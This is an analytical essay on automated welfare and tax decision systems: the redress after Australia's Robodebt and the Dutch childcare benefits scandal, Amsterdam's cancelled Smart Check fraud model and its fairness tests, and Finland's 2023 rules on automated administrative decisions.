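Lawsuits finally forced a decision. In early 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a case in the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton. The government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whom DHS had charged A$2,754. The government had already taken her tax refund of about A$1,700. Officials later recalculated her debt from her actual earnings as A$1.48.

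This time the case continued after the debt was recalculated. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions, also concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, and on 27 November it agreed to court orders declaring that Amato's debt had no valid basis.

The orders, like each of Carney's rulings, concerned only one recipient. But they were public court orders and the government had consented to them, so it could hardly keep defending the same calculation for everyone else.

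### What people got back, and when

In May 2020 the government announced refunds for about 470,000 debts. According to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, it also reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in June. The parties to a class action settled in November 2020, and a Federal Court judge approved the settlement in June 2021.

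| Item | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful debts | A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money that the government collected and had to refund | A$751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, 2020, for the loss of that money in the meantime | A$112 million | Those eligible among the people who had paid |
| Second settlement, 2025, further compensation | A$475 million | About 125,000 |

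The first settlement left out any claim that officials had knowingly done wrong, because the claimants couldn't prove it. The Royal Commission then held public hearings and obtained internal documents, and the claimants used this new evidence to challenge the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. A judge did not approve the agreement until June 2026, when SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

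That total, which matches the sum of the unlawful debts, the two settlements and the extra costs, is more than the government paid. About A$1 billion of the debts were never collected, so cancelling them required no payment, and the government had no right to that money anyway. It paid roughly A$1.4 billion in cash, more than half of which was refunds of people's own money. Compensation was A$587 million.

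The second settlement averages A$3,800 for each of the 125,000 people before deductions. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported a plan to exempt these payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the exemption, compensation for a false debt could have reduced someone's benefit again. Parliament passed the bill on 17 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The litigation funder's share was still in dispute. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the funder had gone to the appeals court in August.

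Someone who paid a false debt in 2016 waited about four years for a refund and ten for the second round of compensation. A successful tribunal appeal was much faster, but a person had to suspect that the official calculation was wrong before appealing, and many reasonably assumed that the government had checked it.

### The Dutch rule that small errors meant full repayment

The Dutch affair involved machine learning, but much of the damage came from a rule that people had written and judges had approved. The tax authority's benefits office paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their entitlement later. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model to choose which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and it scored new ones between 0 and 1. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

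An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores without learning why they had scored high. Allegheny's screeners could weigh the score against a phone call, whereas the Dutch official had a file that the software had marked as suspicious and an instruction to look for faults in it. Other parents came under suspicion as a group because investigators suspected their childminding agency of fraud.

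Faults were often easy to find, and a small one could cost a parent the whole allowance. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €11,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and she could prove that she had paid only €800 of her €1,000 share. A proportionate rule would have cost her about €200, but the benefits office demanded the whole €10,000. If it also labelled her as having acted with intent or gross negligence, it could refuse her a personal payment plan.

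A mother who appealed could present evidence to an independent judge. But from the early 2010s, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Raad van State (the Council of State), the country's highest general administrative court, accepted that the law required full repayment. It abandoned this interpretation on 23 October 2019, five weeks before the court orders in Amato, although parliament hadn't changed the relevant law. Post-decision review had therefore confirmed the error for most of a decade. Verboeket and Van den Brink's point about Dutch law also applied, since a parent could challenge the decision in the administrative courts but not the use of the model.

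Here, too, someone inside the government had noticed the problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote a memo advising it to compensate parents from one of the group investigations, but her superiors didn't follow the advice. She is now the state secretary responsible for the compensation operation, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that she hopes to make her own job unnecessary.

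### An €11.6 billion compensation operation

The Dutch government has promised more than refunds. Each parent it recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000, and the redress operation also covers debts, help from local authorities, and payments to children and former partners. The main figures are in Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) and Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers to the lower house of parliament.

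| Measure | Official figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who had applied by the end of 2025 | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims by then | 43,753 |
| Average award after the full assessment | About €40,400 |
| Spending to the end of 2025 | About €6.9 billion |
| Expected total | €11.6 billion |
| Target for completing financial compensation | End of 2027 |

The expected total is about €265,000 per recognised parent, more than six times the average award. Some of the difference goes to children, former partners and debt relief, but deciding who should get what has also been a large undertaking. At the end of 2025 the compensation agency had the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff.

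The agency first did a quick check of each application, then a full assessment in which a caseworker went through the records year by year and listened to the parent's account. About 14,740 parents, a third of everyone the agency has recognised, failed the quick check but passed the full assessment. The ministry attributes the different outcomes to more time and information, and more room for parents to tell their story. If the agency had stopped after the quick check, it would have repeated the original failing on a large scale.

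The operation has been slow because it is thorough. By the end of 2025 parents had filed 19,903 formal objections, and 8,703 were still open. Courts had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a particular date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79%). It had to pay penalties for being late, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these no longer worked as an incentive, as Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges.

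The remaining work mostly concerns parents who lost more than the standard award covers, such as a home or a business. More than 20,000 had applied for this further compensation by June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000. The committee that used to assess these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government now sends them through two faster routes, the SGH foundation and the MijnHerstel online service.

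Four out of five parents choose SGH, which was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At that pace, it would complete about 4,500 claims in the 15 months left before the deadline, instead of the roughly 10,000 needed. Palmen set up a task force to speed up the work, and in October she still hoped to finish by the end of 2027 and within the budget. The target looks doubtful unless SGH more than doubles its pace.

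The state may also face new obligations. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The same day, the Council of State told the benefits office to give courts more information when parents suspect that it wrongly labelled them as grossly negligent (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie*, 2026). Some parents still can't find out what the office recorded about them, seven years after the Council of State changed its position on repayment.

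Some also argue that the operation has been too generous. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The agency had recognised these parents because it couldn't show that the tax authority had written to them before stopping their allowance. Palmen called this account incorrect and incomplete. She replied that a mailing record shows that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent answered it. She refused to reopen the assessments because the government had promised that recognised parents could keep their money.

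If NRC's figure were right and each of those parents had received only the minimum, the mistaken awards would come to €600 million, about 5% of the expected total. But reassessing tens of thousands of families would be expensive too, and would make people who had already faced one wrongful demand for repayment fear another.

### Correcting a case and correcting the system

When Carney cancelled a debt, that recipient got a correct decision, but the software went on averaging everyone else's income. To fix the problem for everyone, DHS also had to stop using averages as proof, find the people it had already charged on that basis, and refund them without waiting for them to complain. It did all of this only after the lawsuits.

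Money helps explain why individual rulings had so little effect. The average unlawful debt was about A$4,070, so losing a thousand cases in the first tier would have cost DHS around A$4 million. A public ruling that averaging was unlawful put A$1.76 billion at risk. Whatever officials were thinking, an agency in that position has a strong financial reason to accept its defeats quietly.

Publishing rulings weakens that incentive. A lawyer for the woman from the fruit packer's could have cited Carney's reasoning in her case, a journalist could have counted how often DHS was losing, and members of parliament could have asked why it carried on. Publication is also cheap, even including the work of removing names.

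But publication alone wouldn't help people who never appeal. The agency also has to act on the ruling. A rule could require it to either appeal within a fixed time or apply the decision to everyone in the same position. The agency should be able to appeal because tribunal members disagree, and one unusual decision shouldn't change a national programme. But that doesn't justify what DHS did, which was neither to appeal nor to apply the decisions more widely.

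The Dutch affair shows the limits of such a rule. The highest administrative court sided with the benefits office until October 2019, so a duty to follow rulings would have changed nothing before then and might have made officials more confident that they were right. Parents needed someone to question the benefits rule itself, as Palmen did. The missed deadlines also show that an agency can accept that it must obey a court and still fail to do so thousands of times because it lacks the staff or records. Stopping a faulty calculation is much easier than repairing years of its effects, which is the best argument for requiring action after the first few rulings.

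### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, several of which aim to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions again. It also called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language where they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. A separate body would monitor and audit the systems. The Australian Government accepted, or accepted in principle, the 56 recommendations it counted as proposals for reform.

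A response "in principle" leaves the government a lot of discretion. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the framework in November 2024, a year after the government's response and five years after the scheme ended. In its consultation paper, the department asked what safeguards agencies should have to apply before, during and after an automated decision, covering all three points of oversight.

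Parliament acted sooner on the tribunal, and the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy or administration, which should cover a ruling like Carney's. Its president is also responsible for telling ministers and agencies about systemic problems that emerge in its cases. An appeals panel can issue guidance decisions, which other members must take into account.

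These changes fix the secrecy and make someone responsible for reporting faults. They don't go as far as an appeal-or-apply rule. An agency that loses a case must carry out the decision for that person, but the tribunal can't order it to refund everyone else.

Australia's Parliament amended privacy law in 2024. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and many businesses will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also applies when software does something substantially and directly related to a decision, so a human sign-off doesn't remove it. The woman from the fruit packer's could then learn from the policy that a computer had used her tax records, but the agency wouldn't have to include the fact that it had divided her wages by 26.

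## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: careful design, then cancellation

In 2019, Amsterdam's city government began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It wanted to avoid another scandal like Australia's Robodebt or the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which officials carried on despite warnings that something was wrong. The city spent about four years designing and testing the model, used it on real applications for a few months in 2023, and then cancelled it.

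Most of what the public knows about the project comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, published in June 2025. The main article is available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the technical results are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust those figures, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

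### What Smart Check was meant to improve

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Applicants under investigation may wait longer for money they badly need. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the journalists that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

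Smart Check was meant to eventually replace the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of their applications. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

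### Choosing the model and its inputs

The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff could see how much each fact raised or lowered someone's score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam's earlier welfare model had used 315, including age, gender and language skills. Amsterdam left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid indirect clues to them, such as postcodes, which can reveal a lot about ethnic background.

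If a woman leaves her partner, stays with two friends in turn and then applies for welfare, her three addresses might raise her risk score. With an explainable model, an investigator can see that the addresses are the reason, but can't tell from the model whether people who have moved several times deserve more suspicion.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations which details tended to go with errors. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a university laboratory that the city consulted, told the journalists that this risked carrying old prejudices into the new system. If caseworkers had wrongly accused one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to predict more errors from that group. The city also admitted that its staff had used some subjective judgement when deciding which applications to label as worth investigating.

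### Choosing a definition of fairness

The team knew that leaving out nationality wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, so it planned to compare results between groups. This required a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
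| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and for Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate more a measure of the model's efficiency than of harm to vulnerable groups.

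That is a sensible reason, but the chosen measure can hide a large inequality. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group that didn't need investigating, which was about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in this data. A model that wrongly flagged 16% of each group would have met the city's standard. But among applicants who didn't need investigating, it would have flagged 30% of those who were Dutch (16 out of 53) and 40% of those who were not (16 out of 40).

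Technical work can't remove this conflict, because when the groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, a model that makes any mistakes can't equalise both measures at once. Someone has to decide which inequality to accept, and in Amsterdam elected councillors had no part in that decision.

### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the team ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Experts then reviewed the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

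The team ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction from the model. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. In an invented example, investigators found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. Counting each Western case with a problem as 1.25 cases, and each non-Western one as 0.83, turns both totals into 50. For cases without a problem, the two weights are swapped. Nationality and problems are then no longer linked in the weighted data, so a model trained on it is less likely to use an applicant's other details as a substitute for nationality.

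On past applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the model was still biased against men. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected to this approach in a letter to officials. A model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each added characteristic divides people into more and smaller groups, so a test soon has too few cases to detect discrimination. The result for parents supports this objection, since fixing one gap had made another worse.

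### Approval from experts, refusal from welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights, the kind of assessment that Canada requires by directive. *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry for the project in the national algorithm register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better at choosing whom to investigate. The entry still contained both claims when the city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot had contradicted them.

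The Participation Council disagreed with the experts. Its 15 members, who included welfare recipients and their advocates, advised the city on welfare. Officials met with the council about Smart Check three times, starting in the autumn of 2021. The members persuaded the team to use fewer inputs and to drop those that might introduce bias, such as age. They still opposed the project, and in March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

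Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so the 3% figure only partly answers the city's argument. But the members had also feared that the computer would discriminate, and two months after their letter, the first test showed that it did. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought they would never have accepted the model because they were too afraid of another scandal. If he was right, the city was consulting them about how to build the model when they wanted to decide whether to build it.

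The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now present Smart Check as an example of participation. They credit the Participation Council with "valuable input" but leave out its call to stop the project.

Elected city council members had even less influence. They learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

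The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after the cancellation. The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the Participation Council wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. Under the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), a new Advisory Council can comment on plans and projects. The city has to weigh advice that arrives on time, but the Advisory Council can't block a project. Members of the old council can't join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes those who know most about what happened with Smart Check.

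### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model during a pilot in 2023. The pilot lasted from April to July according to the city's register entry, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

According to the City of Amsterdam, when the model flagged an application, one enforcement officer first checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it and advised on the outcome, and someone in another department made the decision. Staff could also send investigators applications that the model hadn't flagged. The city wrote instructions and planned training to reduce automation bias.

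The city wanted to know whether the model was fair and whether it was better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. It failed on both counts. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at choosing them. The bias also returned, this time against other groups.

| Screening | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
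|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, on past applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Applicants with children were also more likely to get a wrongful flag. The city hadn't checked for this.

Accounts differ on how the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible, and the city's description of the procedure fits this version better. If so, the city compared the model with caseworkers' earlier performance on different applicants. A stronger test would have had both screen the same applications independently.

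### Why the earlier tests missed the problem

The training data came from people the city had already chosen to investigate, and more than half of those cases had proved worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

Suppose a model flags 80% of the applications that need investigating and 20% of those that don't. In a test on 1,000 applications, half of which need investigating, it flags 400 correctly and 100 wrongly, so one flag in five is a mistake. If only 70 of 1,000 ordinary applications need investigating, the same model flags 56 correctly and 186 wrongly. More than three-quarters of its flags are then mistakes, and it sends 242 people to investigators, whereas caseworkers would have sent about 70. The 80% and 20% rates are invented, but the pilot went wrong in the same direction.

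Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off score was probably too low, and that raising it could easily have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The team had adjusted the model until a gap disappeared from past data, but the gap could still appear among new applicants. If nationality was less closely linked to errors in 2023 than in the old investigations, a correction based on the old pattern would overcorrect and push the model towards flagging Dutch applicants. Investigators also judged which flags were "wrong", so a change in how strictly they judged different groups would look like a change in the model.

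Some of the reversal could be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged a hypothetical 80 people, and half of all applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean 44 women and 36 men. An unbiased process would produce a split at least that uneven more than 40% of the time. With 800 wrongful flags, the same percentage gap would very rarely occur by chance. Anyone planning a pilot like this should therefore work out beforehand how many applications it needs to detect the bias they are worried about.

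### The cancellation and its price

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" state that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, refused, and told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

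The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The real total is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work. The estimate comes to about €330 per application in the pilot, and the spending did not reduce errors in later decisions.

The spending was still a reasonable gamble, based on the city's projections. A working model would have saved €2.4 million a year, so even a one-in-four chance of success would have justified the cost within the first year of use. IJmker and some colleagues asked what else the money could have bought, such as more staff to talk to residents in person. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

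### Did design-stage involvement work?

The argument that Amsterdam's oversight worked is largely about scale. Robodebt reached hundreds of thousands of people before the government stopped it, while Amsterdam ran fewer than 1,600 applications through a faulty model. The city had set the model's goals in advance and measured whether it met them, and an official was willing to act on disappointing results. De Koning described the attitude as seeing "if it was going to work" instead of insisting that it must.

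This success came from the pilot, though, and owed very little to the earlier reviews, which let a biased model reach real applicants. The explainable design, the careful choice of inputs and the bias tests didn't prevent this either, although the tests did catch a worse problem in the first version. An agency that copied Amsterdam's preparations but skipped the live trial would have ended up with a model that flagged too many people for investigation.

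De Zwart draws a harsher conclusion. He accepts that the city used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend, but sees this as the problem, because it allowed the city to continue with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government has the right to use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. The pilot gives good evidence that this model was no improvement on caseworkers, but it can't settle that dispute, because his objection would apply equally to a model that had passed.

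The Participation Council's members reached the right practical answer 20 months before the city did, without any data. If they had held the kind of veto Green wants to give the public, the city would have saved money and spared some people a needless investigation. But it probably would not have learned that its caseworkers were biased, because that finding came from tests two months after the council's letter. A vote between those tests and the pilot might have worked better. By then everyone would have known that both the model and the caseworkers were biased, and nobody would yet have been investigated because of the model's score.

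### People already investigated, and the caseworkers' bias

Cancelling the model protected future applicants but did nothing for people it had already wrongly flagged. Suppose it had flagged the woman with three addresses, and an investigator had gone through her bank statements and found nothing wrong. The city would have granted her application, perhaps late. She would have had no refusal to appeal, and nobody could have undone the intrusion, as with a needless home visit in Allegheny.

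Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of harm, because an applicant knows that an investigator came to the door but has no way of knowing that women get needless visits more often than men. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, reports 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated people from 2021 to 2023. Only four complaints since 2020 had included the word "discrimination" in their description.

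After the cancellation, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the outcome "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council wasn't surprised by the finding about caseworkers and said its members had always considered the existing process discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

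In the 2024 letter, the city accepted that it can't prevent bias entirely because everyone has some. It pointed out that a second person checks every decision on an application. That check may catch a wrongful refusal, but it is less useful against needless investigations, because these usually still end in the correct decision.

The city's other plan in the letter is more promising. It intended to run a pilot in which investigators would check some people at random as well as those who had aroused suspicion. If caseworkers are referring too many women, investigators will find nothing wrong more often with the women referred than with the men, and the random checks will show whether women really make more errors. Random checks mean investigating some people without reason to suspect them, so the city would have to keep the number small and the checks light. The checks would also provide a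 set of cases that caseworkers hadn't chosen, which Smart Check's designers lacked.

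## Finland's law: full automation in exchange for human review on request

Finnish agencies let software make some final decisions alone, unlike Amsterdam, where Smart Check only chose which welfare applications to investigate and officials still made the decisions. Since 1 May 2023, two Finnish acts have set out when agencies may do this. An agency can give up real-time review if it fulfils a list of duties before using the software and if individuals can request a free human review of unfavourable decisions. The software must follow fixed rules, so it cannot use machine learning.

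### Millions of decisions without a legal basis

The Finnish Tax Administration has used automated decisions since the 1990s. By 2022 it was making at least 14.5 million a year, including about 5 million income tax assessments, according to the government bill that led to the law (*Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, 2022). Kela, the social insurance agency, was making tens of millions a year. Most of these settled accounts with pharmacies, but about 200,000 a year ended or revised someone's basic unemployment allowance and about 70,000 ended a housing allowance.

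Finland had no general law allowing software to make official decisions alone. EU data protection law restricts such decisions when they have significant effects, but a country can permit them by law if it adds safeguards. The government tried to do so one field at a time, in four bills in 2018 and 2019. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected that the bills didn't define precisely enough which decisions software could make. It also asked who would be responsible, since the constitution holds officials accountable for their official acts and no official would have made these decisions. It told the government to study the whole problem and stop proposing separate rules for each field.

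In November 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found the Tax Administration's automated procedure unlawful because it had no proper basis in legislation. The Chancellor of Justice, another official who supervises the legality of public administration, reached a similar conclusion about Kela in April 2021. In a separate case, the Chancellor criticised an employment office whose software had issued an official statement on a person's right to unemployment benefits. The person was not an unemployed jobseeker and had not applied for benefits.

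By then the agencies would have found it very hard to go back to manual decisions. The Tax Administration estimated that it would need about 2,000 more staff to do so.

### Which matters software may decide

The amended Administrative Procedure Act (Suomen säädöskokoelma, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta*, 2023) allows software to decide a matter alone if nothing in it requires case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already judged the parts that do. For example, a tax official may read a taxpayer's reasons for claiming a deduction, decide whether they meet the legal conditions and enter the answer. The software then calculates the tax and issues the decision.

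To find matters suitable for automation, an agency looks for recurring cases that share the same essential features and that it would always decide the same way. The law on a benefit may be vague, but if the agency already treats any income above a certain amount as too high, it can turn that practice into a rule. Citron found programmers making this kind of interpretation unnoticed. Finnish agencies still have to interpret the law before automating it, but they must now do so in writing.

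A person has to write the rules in advance. The Finnish Government explains that this excludes techniques based on probability, such as machine learning. A model trained on past investigations, like Amsterdam's, therefore could not refuse anyone a benefit by itself.

But the restriction has a large gap. According to Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher, the legislation covers only rule-based and fully automated decisions. It does not cover software that collects information or drafts a decision for an official, whatever technique the software uses. The government considered covering some of this preparatory work but dropped the idea after agencies and others called the wording unclear. Most of the new duties might not have applied to the Dutch risk model, which sent suspicious applications to an official.

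According to the bill, a decision still legally counts as automated if an official approves it only as a formality. For an agency to avoid the rules on automated decisions, the official has to examine the decision's content and whether it is correct. This requirement is stricter than the one in Medicare's pilot, which a clinician can satisfy by agreeing with the software every time. Enforcing Finland's requirement still depends on someone noticing when an official approves decisions without reading them.

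Under the law, whether a decision can be automated depends mainly on whether it requires judgement, and little on how much a person could lose. The same conditions apply to a small travel refund and to the end of a housing allowance, whereas Canada's directive imposes more duties as the stakes rise. Software can impose a penalty if the law fixes the amount and the breach is easy to prove. People still make most child-protection decisions because these require judgement about the child's interests.

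Finland's conditions for automation are much better at stopping software from departing from the law than at protecting people from a bad law, such as a harsh rule that is simple to apply. The Dutch demand for full repayment of childcare benefits required very little judgement, and the Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted it until 2019. A similar rule could probably have met the Finnish conditions.

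### Who answers for the rules

Under the second act, on information management in public administration, people responsible for the system replace the official who would have checked each decision. *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*, the text that Finland's parliament approved in February 2023, sets out the act's duties. The table lists them along with the first act's duty to notify people.

| Stage | What the agency must do |
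|---|---|
| Before launch | Document the rules, including how they prevent discrimination, establish the facts, give people a hearing and provide reasons |
| Before launch | Record who checked that the documents are lawful, and make sure the procedure matches them |
| Before launch | Issue a deployment decision giving the legal grounds and the name of whoever made it, and publish it online |
| In each case | Tell the person that the decision was automated and where to find the deployment decision |
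| During use | Monitor the quality of decisions and use suitable technical checks to keep the data accurate and up to date |
| When an error appears | Start correcting it without delay if it could affect decisions, and record its effects |
| For at least five years | Be able to show which rules decided a case and where a person took part |

The agency must also name a person responsible for quality before launch and a person responsible for monitoring and errors afterwards, who can be the same person. Public employees who carry out these duties face nearly the same criminal liability as officials. Some organisations had suggested guidelines instead of legislation, but the government thought this impossible, partly because criminal liability requires duties set out in law.

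Finland's law partly answers Green's worry that caseworkers take the blame for a system's design, because it makes the people who approved the rules liable. Under the act, a named person would have had to approve Robodebt's averaging rule as lawful, despite the lawyers' advice, and publish the grounds for using it. They might still have done so, but at much greater personal risk.

The main weakness is that agencies approve their own systems. Under the bill, a national board would have assessed deployment decisions and could have set a deadline for an agency to respond to serious shortcomings. The act parliament passed doesn't include this check. The bill also described planned testing with recorded results, whereas the act only requires an agency to make sure the procedure matches its documents and to record the main steps it took. The act doesn't require a live trial, which was the only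 test that revealed how badly Amsterdam's model worked in practice.

### One housing allowance, from the rule to the review

As an invented example, suppose Kela writes a rule that ends a housing allowance when monthly income goes above a limit. An expert checks the rule against the law, another employee confirms that the software applies it correctly, and Kela publishes its deployment decision, all without anyone considering back pay.

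A year later, a woman receives €900 that her employer has owed her since the spring. The software treats it as regular wages and ends her €300 monthly allowance. No one at Kela has looked at her case. If she had written an explanation on a form, the duty to hear her might have required the system to pass the case to an official.

Her letter says that the decision was automated and tells her where to find the deployment decision. Unlike an ordinary decision, it doesn't have to name an official she can contact. She asks for a free review, and this time a person has to decide. That person can see that the €900 was a one-off payment and restore her allowance.

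The review happens inside the agency, so it isn't independent, but she can normally appeal to an outside body afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary review procedure also lets the reviewer suspend the original decision in the meantime, which would avoid the gap in payments that troubled the U.S. Supreme Court in *Goldberg*. But suspension is optional, and the new rules set no deadline for the review and provide no compensation for the wait. If the review takes two months and nobody suspends the decision, she is €600 short until Kela pays her back.

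Her case should also help other people. Once Kela recognises that the rule is wrong, it must promptly start correcting it and record the error's effects. Because Kela must be able to show which rules it applied in each case, it should be able to find other people whose back pay the software counted as wages. This is closer to systemic correction than anything Australia had during Robodebt. Correction still depends on the reviewer reporting the problem and Kela accepting that it exists, and separate legislation governs how Kela corrects past decisions.

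An agency doesn't have to offer a human review if the software granted everything the person asked for and nobody else is affected. Other legislation can also depart from the general rules, and the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* proposed some departures for tax and customs. Finnish Customs now uses automation for some requests for review, but not for sanctions. A business that challenges an automated customs decision may therefore get a second automated answer, which could repeat the first, as in South Africa's grant appeals.

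### What the exchange saves

The agencies supplied these estimates before the law took effect, and some of the duties changed before parliament passed it.

| Agency | Yearly saving from automation | Cost of the new duties |
|---|---|---|
| Tax Administration | At least €110 million | €1.28 million in 2023, then €560,000 a year |
| Kela | €7.2 million for student aid alone | About €300,000 in 2023, then €100,000 a year |

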